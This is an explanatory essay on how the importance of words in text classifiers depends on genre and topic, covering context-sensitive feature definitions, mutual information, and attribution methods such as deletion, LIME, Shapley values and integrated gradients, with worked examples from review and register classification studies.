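# How the importance of words depends on context in text models, and how genre cues reveal that context

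## What importance and context mean for words in a text

A text model predicts something from a piece of writing, such as the next word or whether a reviewer liked a product. People who want to explain a prediction usually look for the words that mattered to it, and which words mattered often depends on the kind of text. Turney observed in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) that "unpredictable" may count against a car, as in "unpredictable steering", but could count in favour of a film, as in "unpredictable plot". His program for sorting online reviews into recommendations and warnings therefore scored pairs of neighbouring words, so that a noun could provide context for the adjective. He offered the "unpredictable" example as an illustration, and acknowledged that he had not shown two-word phrases to be necessary for accurate sorting.

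*Measuring Praise and Criticism* restates the example but describes the film use as "positive (or neutral)". If the film use is positive, the word is praise for films and criticism for cars. If it is neutral, the word helps to decide verdicts on cars but not on films. A word has conditional importance if it matters in one context but not in another.

### Three senses of importance

A feature is any property of a text that a model can use. The presence of a given word is the simplest kind, an input feature. Researchers call features important in at least three senses, and a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

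One sense is a weight in the training loss. Training adjusts a model so as to shrink a number, the loss, that adds up its errors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features through a narrow layer and rebuild the list on the other side. Their loss was

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the true value of feature i, x′ᵢ the rebuilt value and Iᵢ the importance. The experimenters chose every Iᵢ in advance. In one series they set Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so that an error on each feature cost 70% as much as the same error on the one before. Each feature has a single Iᵢ for all inputs, which is exactly what a word like "unpredictable" puts in doubt.

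A word's importance can also mean how much information it gives about the answer. This is a property of the data and does not depend on a trained model. If a word appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, its presence alone gives no information about whether a review is favourable.

Most explanation tools treat a word's importance as its contribution to one model's prediction for one text. A word score is the number a tool gives to a word for that prediction. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) splits scoring into two steps. First, a value function assigns a number to every subset of the features, either for a single input or for the whole data set. Then a second function turns those numbers into a score for each feature.

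These senses of importance can differ. Suppose "unpredictable" and "erratic" always occur together in reviews of cars. Both words carry the same information, yet a model could rely on "erratic" alone, and "unpredictable" would then contribute nothing to its predictions. A model can also rely on a word that predicted the answer only by chance in the training data. According to *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024), a positive weight in scores that explain a model implies only that the feature is useful to that particular model. *Null importance* (2026) states more broadly that functional, statistical, risk-based and causal notions of importance are not equivalent in general, and that how they relate varies with the dependence and redundancy in the data. Words in running text are highly dependent and redundant, so the notions are likely to diverge there.

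### Genre, topic and genre cues

Context means the circumstance that changes what a word tells the model. For whole texts the main candidates are genre and topic.

*Automatic Detection of Text Genre* (Kessler, Nunberg and Schütze, 1997) defines a genre as any widely recognised class of texts that share a communicative purpose or other function, provided that the function is connected to some formal cues and the class is open to new members. Editorials are a genre under this definition. Persuasive texts as a whole are not, because they include sermons, prayers and advertisements, which have no form in common. John Donne's sermons have a distinctive form, but they are not a genre either because no new ones can be added.

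Genres can be divided into facets, which are properties that separate classes of text for some practical purpose and correlate with features a computer can count. For example, a newspaper story about a Balkan peace initiative is a broadcast rather than a message directed at someone, which shows in how it uses "you", and it is a narrative, which shows in its many past-tense verbs. Because a genre is mostly a bundle of such facets, a program can classify kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Financial analysts' reports use "we" as editorials and annual reports do, and contain few question marks, so the program can classify them as institutional and non-argumentative.

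A genre cue is any word, phrase or piece of formatting that makes one genre more probable than another. Kessler and colleagues counted terms of address such as "Mr.", Latinate affixes, words for dates, question marks, capitalised words and acronyms, and calculated ratios such as words per sentence. Using 55 cues and no grammatical analysis, their best network assigned 79% of 97 held-out texts to the correct genre out of six. Always guessing the most common genre would have scored 33%. The test set was small (it had only five legal texts, for instance), but the margin is wide enough to show that surface features help identify a text's genre. Genre also affects how words are used and what they mean. Kessler and colleagues report that "trend" occurs as a verb 35 times as often in the *Journal of Commerce* as in *Sociological Abstracts*, and that "pretty" is far more likely to mean "rather" in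 informal writing.

A text's topic is what it is about, whatever its genre. *Organize the Web* (2025), a scheme for sorting web pages, makes a similar distinction between "topic", meaning subject matter, and "format", which covers style, intent and venue. One document can have both labels. In an example from *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024), a customer's comments on a jazz album have the genre "review" and the topic "entertainment"; other reviews are about science or history. According to *ChatGPT* (2023), a paper on automatic genre identification, keywords alone are not enough to identify a text's genre.

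By these definitions, Turney's two phrases differ in topic rather than genre, since both come from reviews. Genre and topic are easy to confuse because they tend to vary together. According to *Conventions and Mutual Expectations* (2022), stylistic variation depends strongly on subject matter, and a difference in form without a difference in function does not make two genres. Changing the genre of the texts in an experiment will therefore often change their topic too, so researchers have to rule out topic as the cause before they attribute an effect to genre.

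### Primary, contextual and irrelevant features

*The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* (Turney, 1996) defines context precisely for programs that learn to assign a class Y from features X₁ to Xₘ. The definitions depend on how many other features one must know before a given feature changes the probability of any class. A primary feature requires none, so it is informative by itself. A contextual feature requires at least one, so it is informative only in combination with others. An irrelevant feature is uninformative in any combination. In recognising spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

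These definitions fixed a flaw in Turney's earlier *Robust Classification with Context-Sensitive Features*, which counted a feature as contextual only if it helped once all the others were known. Under that rule, a contextual feature with an exact duplicate was classed as irrelevant because it added no information beyond the duplicate. This flaw would be serious for text, where several cues commonly indicate the same genre.

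A feature X₁ is weakly context-sensitive to a feature X₂ if, in some setting, each still changes the probability of a class when the other is known. This relation is symmetric, but Turney's intuition was that it should run one way, so he added a strong form, in which X₁ must also be primary and X₂ contextual. His colleagues disagreed about which form they preferred, and he published both.

His worked example has two classes and features that are either 0 or 1. To bring it closer to text, let X₁ = 1 mean that some word is present, let X₂ be the genre, and let Y = 1 be a favourable verdict. From Turney's table of joint probabilities one can compute the probability of a favourable verdict in every situation:

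| | Genre X₂ = 0 | Genre X₂ = 1 | Genre unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word present (X₁ = 1) | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Word absent (X₁ = 0) | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Word unknown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the probability of a favourable verdict is 0.5 for either genre, so the genre alone carries no information. The word's presence lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.44, which makes an unfavourable verdict the best guess. If the genre is also known to be X₂ = 1, the probability rises to 0.53 and the best guess becomes favourable. The word is therefore primary, the genre is contextual, and the word is strongly context-sensitive to the genre. The left-hand column shows this dependence more clearly. In genre 0 the word lowers the probability of a favourable verdict from 0.70 to 0.30, while in genre 1 it raises it slightly, from 0.47 to 0.53. The overall figure of 0.44 combines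 a strong effect with a weak opposite one, so it describes neither genre.

Turney proved no theorems about these definitions and ran no experiments on them, and he named two obstacles to using them. In a finite sample, chance alone makes nearly every feature look primary, so one needs a threshold for how large a difference counts. It is also infeasible to search every subset of a long list of features, such as a vocabulary. The earlier paper does offer some evidence that using context improves classification. A simple classifier recognised 56% of 462 vowels from speakers who were not in its training data. It recognised 66% when it combined three ways of using the speaker's identity and sex, one of which gave more weight to the features most useful in a given context. Used alone, none of the three raised the figure above 58%.

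### Context as a change in information

Probabilities show that a word's effect changes, and it would help to have a single quantity for how much the word is worth in each context. Mutual information is such a quantity. Written I(Y; X), it is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from learning X, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016), in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*, use it to define context-dependence. An input X is context-dependent if, for some known values b of some other inputs B and some value c of the context C,

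I(Y; X | B = b, C = c) ≠ I(Y; X | B = b).

Learning the context changes how much information X provides. In the table above, the word provides about 0.010 bits if we ignore the genre, 0.119 bits in genre 0 and 0.003 bits in genre 1 (this arithmetic is not in either paper).

An input is context-complementary in a given context if the context never lowers its information, whatever else one knows, and context-redundant if the context never raises it. The word in Turney's table is context-complementary in genre 0 and context-redundant in genre 1.

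Mutual information has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word like "unpredictable" makes praise more or less likely. Suppose there are equal numbers of film and car reviews, and the word is equally common in both. It raises the chance of praise from 0.3 to 0.7 for films and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 for cars. The word then gives about 0.12 bits of information about praise in each group, but none in the pooled data. A test that compared films with cars would find no difference. For this reason, Sutera and colleagues reject that comparison as a general definition and instead compare each context with the case where the context is unknown.

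Averaging can hide a variable's dependence on context, even when its importance in each context is compared with its importance when the context is unknown. Sutera and colleagues give an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a context C, each 0 or 1 with all combinations equally likely, and an output Y from 0 to 3. When X₂ equals C, Y is a copy of X₁. When they differ, Y is 2 or 3 at random, regardless of X₁. If X₂ is known to be 0 and the context is unknown, X₁ provides 0.5 bits of information about Y. It provides one bit in context 0 and none in context 1. If X₂ is 1, the two contexts swap roles. Averaged over X₂, X₁ provides 0.5 bits in either context, the same as when the context is unknown. A study that computed one average importance per genre could therefore find the same figure in every genre for a word that is informative in one genre and useless in another, depending on the other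 words. X₁ is neither complementary nor redundant here. (Sutera and colleagues print the same pair of inequalities for both contexts, but by their own rule the inequalities swap.) X₂ is complementary because it provides no information when the context is unknown and one bit when it is known.

Other cases are easier to detect. In another of their artificial problems, Y is 2 whenever X₁ = 0; otherwise Y copies X₂ in context 0 and X₃ in context 1. Their importance measure is a weighted average of an input's mutual information with Y over all the sets of other inputs one might already know. X₁ scores 1.0 in both contexts. X₂ scores 0.5 in context 0 and 0 in context 1, X₃ scores the reverse, and each scores 0.125 when the context is left out. The importance of X₂ and X₃ is purely conditional on context, and a single ranking for all contexts would list them as two equally minor inputs.

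One input's context-dependence can also make other inputs context-dependent. Sutera and colleagues used the seven segments of a digital display as inputs for recognising a digit, and made three of them meaningless in one context. The other four behaved identically in both contexts, but their importance still changed. The importance of one rose from 0.58 to 0.81 in the context where the three were meaningless, because recognising the digit depended more on it. Similarly, a word can gain importance in a genre simply because the words it usually appears with have lost theirs.

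Sutera and colleagues raise two objections to Turney's definitions. First, they find it counter-intuitive that a perfect copy of the context does not count as context-sensitive because it adds nothing once the context is known. In text, such a copy would be a phrase that occurs in every document of one genre and nowhere else. Under their definition, such a phrase can be context-dependent because its information drops to zero once the genre is known, which seems a better description of a pure genre cue. Second, they find it unnatural that strong context-sensitivity requires the context to be uninformative alone. Turney's 2002 review data support this second objection. Half of the 120 film reviews were recommendations, against 59% of all 410 reviews, so knowing that a review was of a film already changed the odds of a recommendation. No word in that collection could therefore be strongly context-sensitive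 to whether the review was of a film. The objection does not apply to weak context-sensitivity, or to the definition by mutual information, which requires only that the context be relevant in some combination.

### Features as directions inside a model

As a neural network processes a text, each layer between the input and the answer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. These form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. An internal feature is a property of the text that the model encodes in its activations, such as "is written in French". A widely held hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the vector extends further in that direction the more strongly the property holds. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which forces some directions to overlap. The overlap causes interference,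 in which one active feature disturbs the readout of another.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features, each present with probability p, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder interprets a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and it misses both. If the features are independent, this happens with probability p². Rare features can therefore share a number with few errors, and features that never occur together, the extreme case of anti-correlation, could share one in this scheme with no errors. Features that belong to different genres would almost never occur together. Shi and colleagues also warn that reading a feature out of the activations does not show that the network uses it.

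### Where importance could lie

Importance may lie in one of three places. It may lie in the word, in which case a score for each word adequately explains a prediction and context only adjusts the score. It may lie in the word together with its context, in which case any score for the word alone is an average over different contexts. Or it may lie in the model's internal features, with words as the evidence that activates them. "Unpredictable" could then activate one feature in a car review and another in a film review, each with a steady meaning.

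The three views make the same predictions for many texts. They differ on whether a small model stores a feature differently when the feature matters in only one context, and on whether a genre cue changes how the model processes other words or affects the answer directly. They also differ on how to divide credit between a word and its context when neither has an effect alone, and on whether word scores can be correct on tasks where the experimenter has planted the true cause.

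## The case for giving each word its own score

In a linear classifier, a word's contribution to a prediction is an exact quantity that anyone can read off the model. The usual version for text ignores word order and treats a text as a "bag of words", a list of counts x₁ to x_d with one count for each word in the vocabulary. It then computes

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where b is a constant and wⱼ is the weight that word j received in training. Word j contributes wⱼxⱼ, whatever else the text contains. According to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug linear models.

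Suppose a review classifier has b = 0 and gives "good" a weight of +2, "slow" a weight of −1 and every other word a weight of 0. It classifies a review as favourable if the total is positive. The text "good but slow" scores 2 − 1 = 1, so it is classified as favourable, and the weights of "good" and "slow" fully explain the score.

A neural network has no such list of weights, because its response to a word can depend on all the other words. People who defend word scores therefore explain one text at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe an explanation as a small model in its own right:

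g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i stays in the text and 0 if it is missing, φᵢ is the word's score, and φ₀ is the output with every word missing. They showed that six existing methods had this form.

Scoring one text at a time also accounts for Turney's "unpredictable" example. The word can score −1 in a car review and +1 in a film review because each score applies to one occurrence in one text. Giving each word its own score requires only that the scores within a text add up to nearly the whole prediction.

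### Deleting a word

The simplest way to score a word is to remove it, run the model again and record the change:

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Deleting "good" from the example lowers the total from 1 to −1, so "good" scores +2. Deleting "slow" raises it from 1 to 2, so "slow" scores −1.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied deletion to three networks that graded the sentiment of sentences. They scored each word by the relative change in −log P when it was deleted, where P is the probability the network gave to the correct label. A positive score means the network did worse without the word. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but their results follow this convention.) In the most accurate network, the words with the highest average scores were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful".

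Negative scores helped diagnose mistakes. In the favourable sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83, so erasing it removed 83% of the network's loss. These scores measure how much a word helps the network reach the correct label. When the prediction is wrong, that differs from how much the word contributed to the prediction.

Deletion needs no access to a model's internal workings. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same procedure under the name occlusion. One masks or replaces a token (a word or piece of a word) and measures the change in a target such as the log-probability of a generated token.

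### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many words at once and looks for a linear model that reproduces the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how its standard software handles a text:

1. Draw a random number of distinct words and delete every occurrence of them. Repeat this to make 5,000 variants of the text.
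2. Run the model on each variant i to get an output yᵢ.
3. Give each variant a weight πᵢ that shrinks as the number of deleted words grows. A setting called the bandwidth controls how fast it shrinks.
4. Find the coefficients β that minimise Σᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)², where zᵢⱼ is 1 if variant i still contains word j. The coefficient βⱼ is the word's score.

The software also slightly penalizes large coefficients, but Mardaoui and Garreau found the effect negligible for ordinary documents. Without the penalty, LIME returns exactly +2 and −1 in the example, because a linear formula fits every variant perfectly.

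LIME came without a proof that it gives sensible answers even for simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau supplied one, showing that for a linear model, a word's LIME score is approximately the word's weight in the model times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare in the collection. They also found that a score's sign can change with LIME's bandwidth, which nobody has a principled way to choose. In one of their examples, "came" counted against the predicted class at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25.

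Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier had learned to rely on irrelevant words. It sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. After the experimenters removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup test but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

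Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then improved the faulty classifier by using LIME's scores to mark words for deletion. Over three rounds, accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. They spent just under 11 minutes per classifier. Word scores suited this task because a header word like "Posting" is a bad reason for the prediction in any context.

### Shapley values

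Deletion measures what a word adds to an otherwise complete text. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group of players, average what it adds to every possible selection of the other words. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in S are present, measured from its output with no words, and let N be the set of all d words. The score of word i is

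φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of words in S. Equivalently, one can put the words in some order, add them one at a time, record the change in output when word i arrives, and average that change over all orders.

Two orders matter in the example. Adding "good" first raises the total from 0 to 2, and adding it after "slow" raises the total from −1 to 1. Both changes are +2, so their average is +2. "Slow" likewise lowers the total by 1 in either order.

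An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d selections of words, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible for more than 20 features. For longer texts one samples random orders instead. Lundberg and Lee found another route. They proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one drops the penalty and gives a variant that keeps k of the d words the weight

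(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and don't in general give this result.

To calculate a Shapley value, one must first decide what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP uses the model's average output given the words that are present. For a linear model whose words occur independently, the score becomes wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), where E[xⱼ] is the word's average count. If "good" appears once in 40% of reviews and never in the rest, its score in the example falls from 2 to 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. Both scores are correct, but 2 is measured against an empty text and 1.2 against an average review.

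### Integrated gradients

Networks turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, so we can measure how steeply the output rises as one of those numbers increases. This slope is called the gradient. The gradient at the text itself can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

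Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. For a model F, the score of input number i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In practice, one averages the gradient over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points on the line and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. In the example, with word counts as inputs and zero as the baseline, the gradients are 2 and −1 everywhere on the line, so the scores are again +2 and −1.

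Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. High scores for "how many" matched the rules that people write for this task, and those for "total number" suggested a new rule. The scores also showed that the name "charles" triggered predictions of a yes/no question, clearly because of a chance pattern in the training data.

For text, they recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. No real text produces this input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a model never learned to interpret a zero or padding embedding as missing information, and treats the choice of baseline as more important than the algorithm.

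### What the guarantees promise

Shapley values and integrated gradients are appealing largely because they provably satisfy certain properties. One is that the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that this lets one read each score as a share of the change in output. The property doesn't ensure that the shares are right, since giving "good" the whole +1 and "slow" nothing would also satisfy it.

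Symmetry rules out some bad ways of dividing credit among inputs. It requires two inputs to receive equal scores if they have equal values in both the text and the baseline and swapping them never changes the model's output. This depends on how the model treats the words, not what they mean, so two synonyms can score differently. Symmetry rarely applies in a network that is sensitive to word order, since few pairs of words in a sentence are interchangeable.

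An input that never makes a difference also scores zero. The difference is to the model's output with integrated gradients, but to v with Shapley values, so there it depends on the definition of absence. Suppose "good" and "great" always occur together, in half of all reviews, and a classifier gives "good" a weight of +2 and "great" a weight of 0. If an absent word counts as zero, "great" scores 0. If v is the average output given the words present, the presence of "great" implies that "good" is there too, and each word scores 0.5. In the second calculation, "great" gets a score because it carries information about the output, although the classifier ignores it. Sarpong and Commey note that these two kinds of definition agree only when the features are independent, and words in running text are not independent.

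Integrated gradients also satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same scores. This prevents irrelevant details of a network's construction from affecting an explanation, but it also means the scores can't distinguish two networks that reach the same answers in different ways.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of the additive form with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that any feature missing from the input scores zero. Consistency means that a word's score does not fall if the model changes so that the word adds at least as much as before to every selection of other words. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this uniqueness result. The proof takes a definition of absence as given, so the scores are unique only for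 that definition. Sundararajan and colleagues proved a similar theorem, that integrated gradients are the only symmetric method among those that follow a single path from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions.

### Why the methods agree on additive models

The agreement on +2 and −1 holds for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each word, f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Both methods are linear, meaning that a word's score for a sum of models is the sum of its scores for each model, so one can score each function separately. Words that don't appear in a function score zero for it. Since the scores must add up to the function's change from the baseline, the one word that does appear receives all of it, gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ). Replacing that word with its baseline value and running the model again changes the output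 by the same amount.

The strongest argument for word scores is that when words don't interact, every method that satisfies these few properties gives the same scores for a given baseline, and those scores fully account for the prediction.

Whether words interact can depend on how one measures the output. Many classifiers convert the total f into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)). In the example this gives 0.73 for "good but slow" and 0.50 for an empty text. The methods agree about the total but not about the probability (these figures are a calculation for this example and do not come from the papers):

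| Method | Total: "good" | Total: "slow" | Probability: "good" | Probability: "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +2 | −1 | +0.46 | −0.15 |
| Shapley values | +2 | −1 | +0.42 | −0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | +2 | −1 | +0.46 | −0.23 |

The Shapley values and the integrated gradients each sum to the actual change of 0.23, but the deletion scores sum to 0.31. The conversion from total to probability is curved, so one word's effect on the probability depends on the other word. An analyst can avoid this problem by scoring each word's effect on the total instead. That doesn't help with a network in which the words interact before the conversion. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address interactions between inputs.

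### Stable keywords for web registers

Word scores have proved useful even for a network that is far from additive. *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) used them to find keywords for kinds of web text. The data came from the Corpus of Online Registers of English, nearly 50,000 texts that annotators had labelled by register, the paper's term for genre. The eight registers include how-to texts, lyrics, opinion and interactive discussion, and some texts have more than one label.

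They trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to predict the labels from two thirds of 38,760 texts and tested it on the rest. For each correct prediction, they computed integrated gradients, added them up for each token, and kept the 20 highest-scoring words in the document. They averaged each word's scores by register. They repeated the process 100 times with new random splits and a newly initialised output layer, and kept only words selected in more than 70% of the rounds.

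Repeating the selection over many rounds was essential. Before filtering, the top ten words for informational description included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears", and none of the ten had been selected in more than three rounds. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th. To collect 100 stable keywords for a register, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go to rank 22,940 on average. They attribute this to noise in the scores, but rarity must also have contributed, because a word that occurs in only a few documents is missing from the test texts in many rounds.

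The filtered keywords fit their registers. Those for how-to texts include "how", "recipe", "ingredients" and "preheat", and those for interactive discussion include "question", "answer", "forum" and "thread". About 83% of the keywords were unique to one register, compared with 30% for a simple list of words with high TF-IDF values. Spoken texts, which the model identified poorly, yielded no stable keywords.

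Some of the keywords reflect topic more than genre. The narrative list contains "bundesliga", "nba" and "playoffs", and the opinion list contains "psalm" and "bible". The classifier may well rely on these words, since sports reports are a common kind of narrative on the web, but the words don't define either genre.

Rönnqvist and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the same splits. It was slightly less accurate, with an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false labels) of 65% against 68% for XLM-R. But its keywords were more stable, with the top 100 appearing in 92% of rounds on average, against 74% for XLM-R. They were also more distinct, with 91% unique to one register. XLM-R's keywords scored higher, at 44% against 40%, on how much more often a register's keywords appear in its own texts than in others. That small advantage is weak evidence because the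 researchers had tuned their method on these same measures. Word scores averaged over many texts and trained models described well what a network associates with each genre, but a single score from a single model would have been a poor guide.

### Word scores for large language models

Auditors of large language models want word scores because they often have no other way to examine a model. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) argue that people who check models for legal, medical and regulatory uses need to know how the output depends on each input token, even when they can only send prompts and read replies. These auditors can't compute gradients, and the same prompt can produce different replies by chance, so the paper's procedure estimates the output's sensitivity to each token from the distribution of replies.

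Random replies also undermine the guarantees of Shapley values, which assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP*. They applied Shapley values to decision-support systems built on large language models and found that only some ways of implementing the calculation preserve the guarantees.

Other researchers use the scores to find and mask suspicious words. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict from clinical notes whether a patient will go home the next day. A note may already contain the answer, as in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The procedure trains a first model only to examine it. It then adds up SHAP scores over the training notes to find words that contribute disproportionately to predictions of discharge,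 masks those words ("tomorrow" in this example) and trains a second model. Using the scores to choose which words to remove is less demanding than using them to explain why the model made a particular prediction.

*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) similarly uses integrated gradients to find the words that trigger a model's defensive responses. It divides each word's score by the word's frequency in English so that common words don't outrank likely triggers. The adjusted scores no longer sum to the change in output, so they can rank candidate triggers without measuring how much each one contributed.

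## The case that a word's importance depends on the kind of text

A single fixed weight suits a word only if the word tells a model the same thing in every text that contains it. Turney's review classifier shows how that can fail. It scored each two-word phrase by how strongly web pages associate the phrase with "excellent" rather than "poor":

score = log₂ [ hits(phrase near "excellent") × hits("poor") / ( hits(phrase near "poor") × hits("excellent") ) ]

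where hits is the number of pages a search engine found. If the phrases in a review had a positive average, the program classified the review as a recommendation. A phrase had the same score in every review, and accuracy varied with the subject: 84% for cars, 80% for banks, 71% for travel destinations and 66% for films.

In a five-star review of *The Matrix*, "more evil" scored −4.4, although the reviewer was admiring a character's way of speaking. Turney explains that a car with good parts is usually a good car, but an evil character doesn't make a film bad. He tried adding a constant to the average of every film review to offset the unpleasant scenes, but accuracy did not improve, which suggests that unfavourable reviews often mention pleasant scenes too. Pairing each adjective with a neighbouring word doesn't solve the problem, because "more evil" is unpleasant wherever it appears, and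 in a film review an unpleasant phrase is weak evidence of the reviewer's verdict. The sample covered only two films and two car models, so the size of the accuracy gap between film and car reviews is uncertain.

### Moving a classifier between product types

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied classifiers trained on reviews of one type of product and applied to reviews of another. They used 1,000 favourable and 1,000 unfavourable Amazon reviews for each of four product types. Their method finds "pivot" words that predict whether a review of the first type is favourable and are also common in unlabelled reviews of the second. It then learns which other words tend to appear with the pivots, so that it can infer whether an unfamiliar word is positive or negative.

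Mansour, Refaei and colleagues (2013), in *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink*, later set Blitzer's results beside two classifiers of their own. One learned from the same product type it was tested on, and the other from the remaining three types together:

| Reviews tested | Same product type | Another type, with Blitzer's adaptation | Other three types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 81.5% | 74.6% | 79.0% |
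| DVDs | 83.0% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| Electronics | 84.5% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| Kitchen appliances | 83.5% | 82.1% | 80.0% |

Even with adaptation, accuracy after a move is one to seven points below that of a classifier trained on the right product. It is tempting to conclude that the words changed their importance, but missing vocabulary would have the same effect. A classifier trained on books has never seen many of the words that people use about kitchen appliances. In a larger collection of 27 domains (product types and other sources of text), Mansour and colleagues found that an average pair of domains shared only about 12% of their features. A word that occurs only in book reviews can have one weight for all texts without causing a single error. Training on three product types together recovers most of the loss for books and DVDs, as one would expect if missing vocabulary were a large part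 of the problem. (Each test used 400 reviews, so gaps of two or three points may be chance.)

The case against giving each word a single weight therefore has to be based on words that occur in both kinds of text and serve a different function in each.

### Words that communities use differently

In *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) built a separate list of word sentiments for each of Reddit's 250 largest communities and found that the lists varied substantially. Their leading example is "soft", whose sentiment depends on the community.

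Their method, SentProp, needs a few seed words of known polarity but no labelled texts. *Using Sentiment Induction to Understand Variation in Gendered Online Communities* (2018) applies it by first counting which words occur within four words of each other in a community's comments and turning the counts into an embedding for each word. Random walks then start from the positive seeds and from the negative seeds and move between words with similar embeddings. A word's sentiment depends on how likely the positive walks are to reach it compared with the negative ones. The study scored the 5,000 most frequent words in each community and averaged the results over 50 resampled runs.

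These lists show that people use the same word alongside different words, but they do not establish that its importance for a prediction differs. The method also assumes that the seed words keep their polarity in every community, since otherwise the scores would not be comparable. The 2018 study gave a word zero in any community where it had no score, so a zero can mean either that the word is neutral or that nobody measured it.

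### Why "fit" predicts a bad review

A word can also predict a sentiment that its dictionary meaning doesn't suggest. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained a linear classifier for each of five categories of Amazon products, using 200,000 one-star and five-star reviews per category. In the automotive category, "fit" predicted negative reviews. Buyers expect a car part to fit, so satisfied customers rarely mention it, and the people who write about fit are mostly those whose part didn't fit.

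The word "problems" predicts a favourable verdict because people write "no more problems" and "without any problems". This may be partly because the classifiers looked at single words and ignored very common ones. Standard lists of common words usually include "no" and "not", so such a classifier can't distinguish "no problems" from "problems". Other words appear in both praise and complaints. Reviewers write "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes", or "worth the money" and "waste of money". The weight of "minutes" or "money" averages these uses by how often each occurs.

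To check that such weights were not due to chance, Qu and colleagues limited their main experiment to words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse. They asked 300 crowd workers which verdict these words predicted. Without help, the workers were right half the time, the same as guessing. The language model BART also misjudged "fit", giving a probability above 0.8 that the word was positive even when the prompt included the product category. Across 600 words, BART's ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with people's first impressions, and neither reflected why reviewers mention a word.

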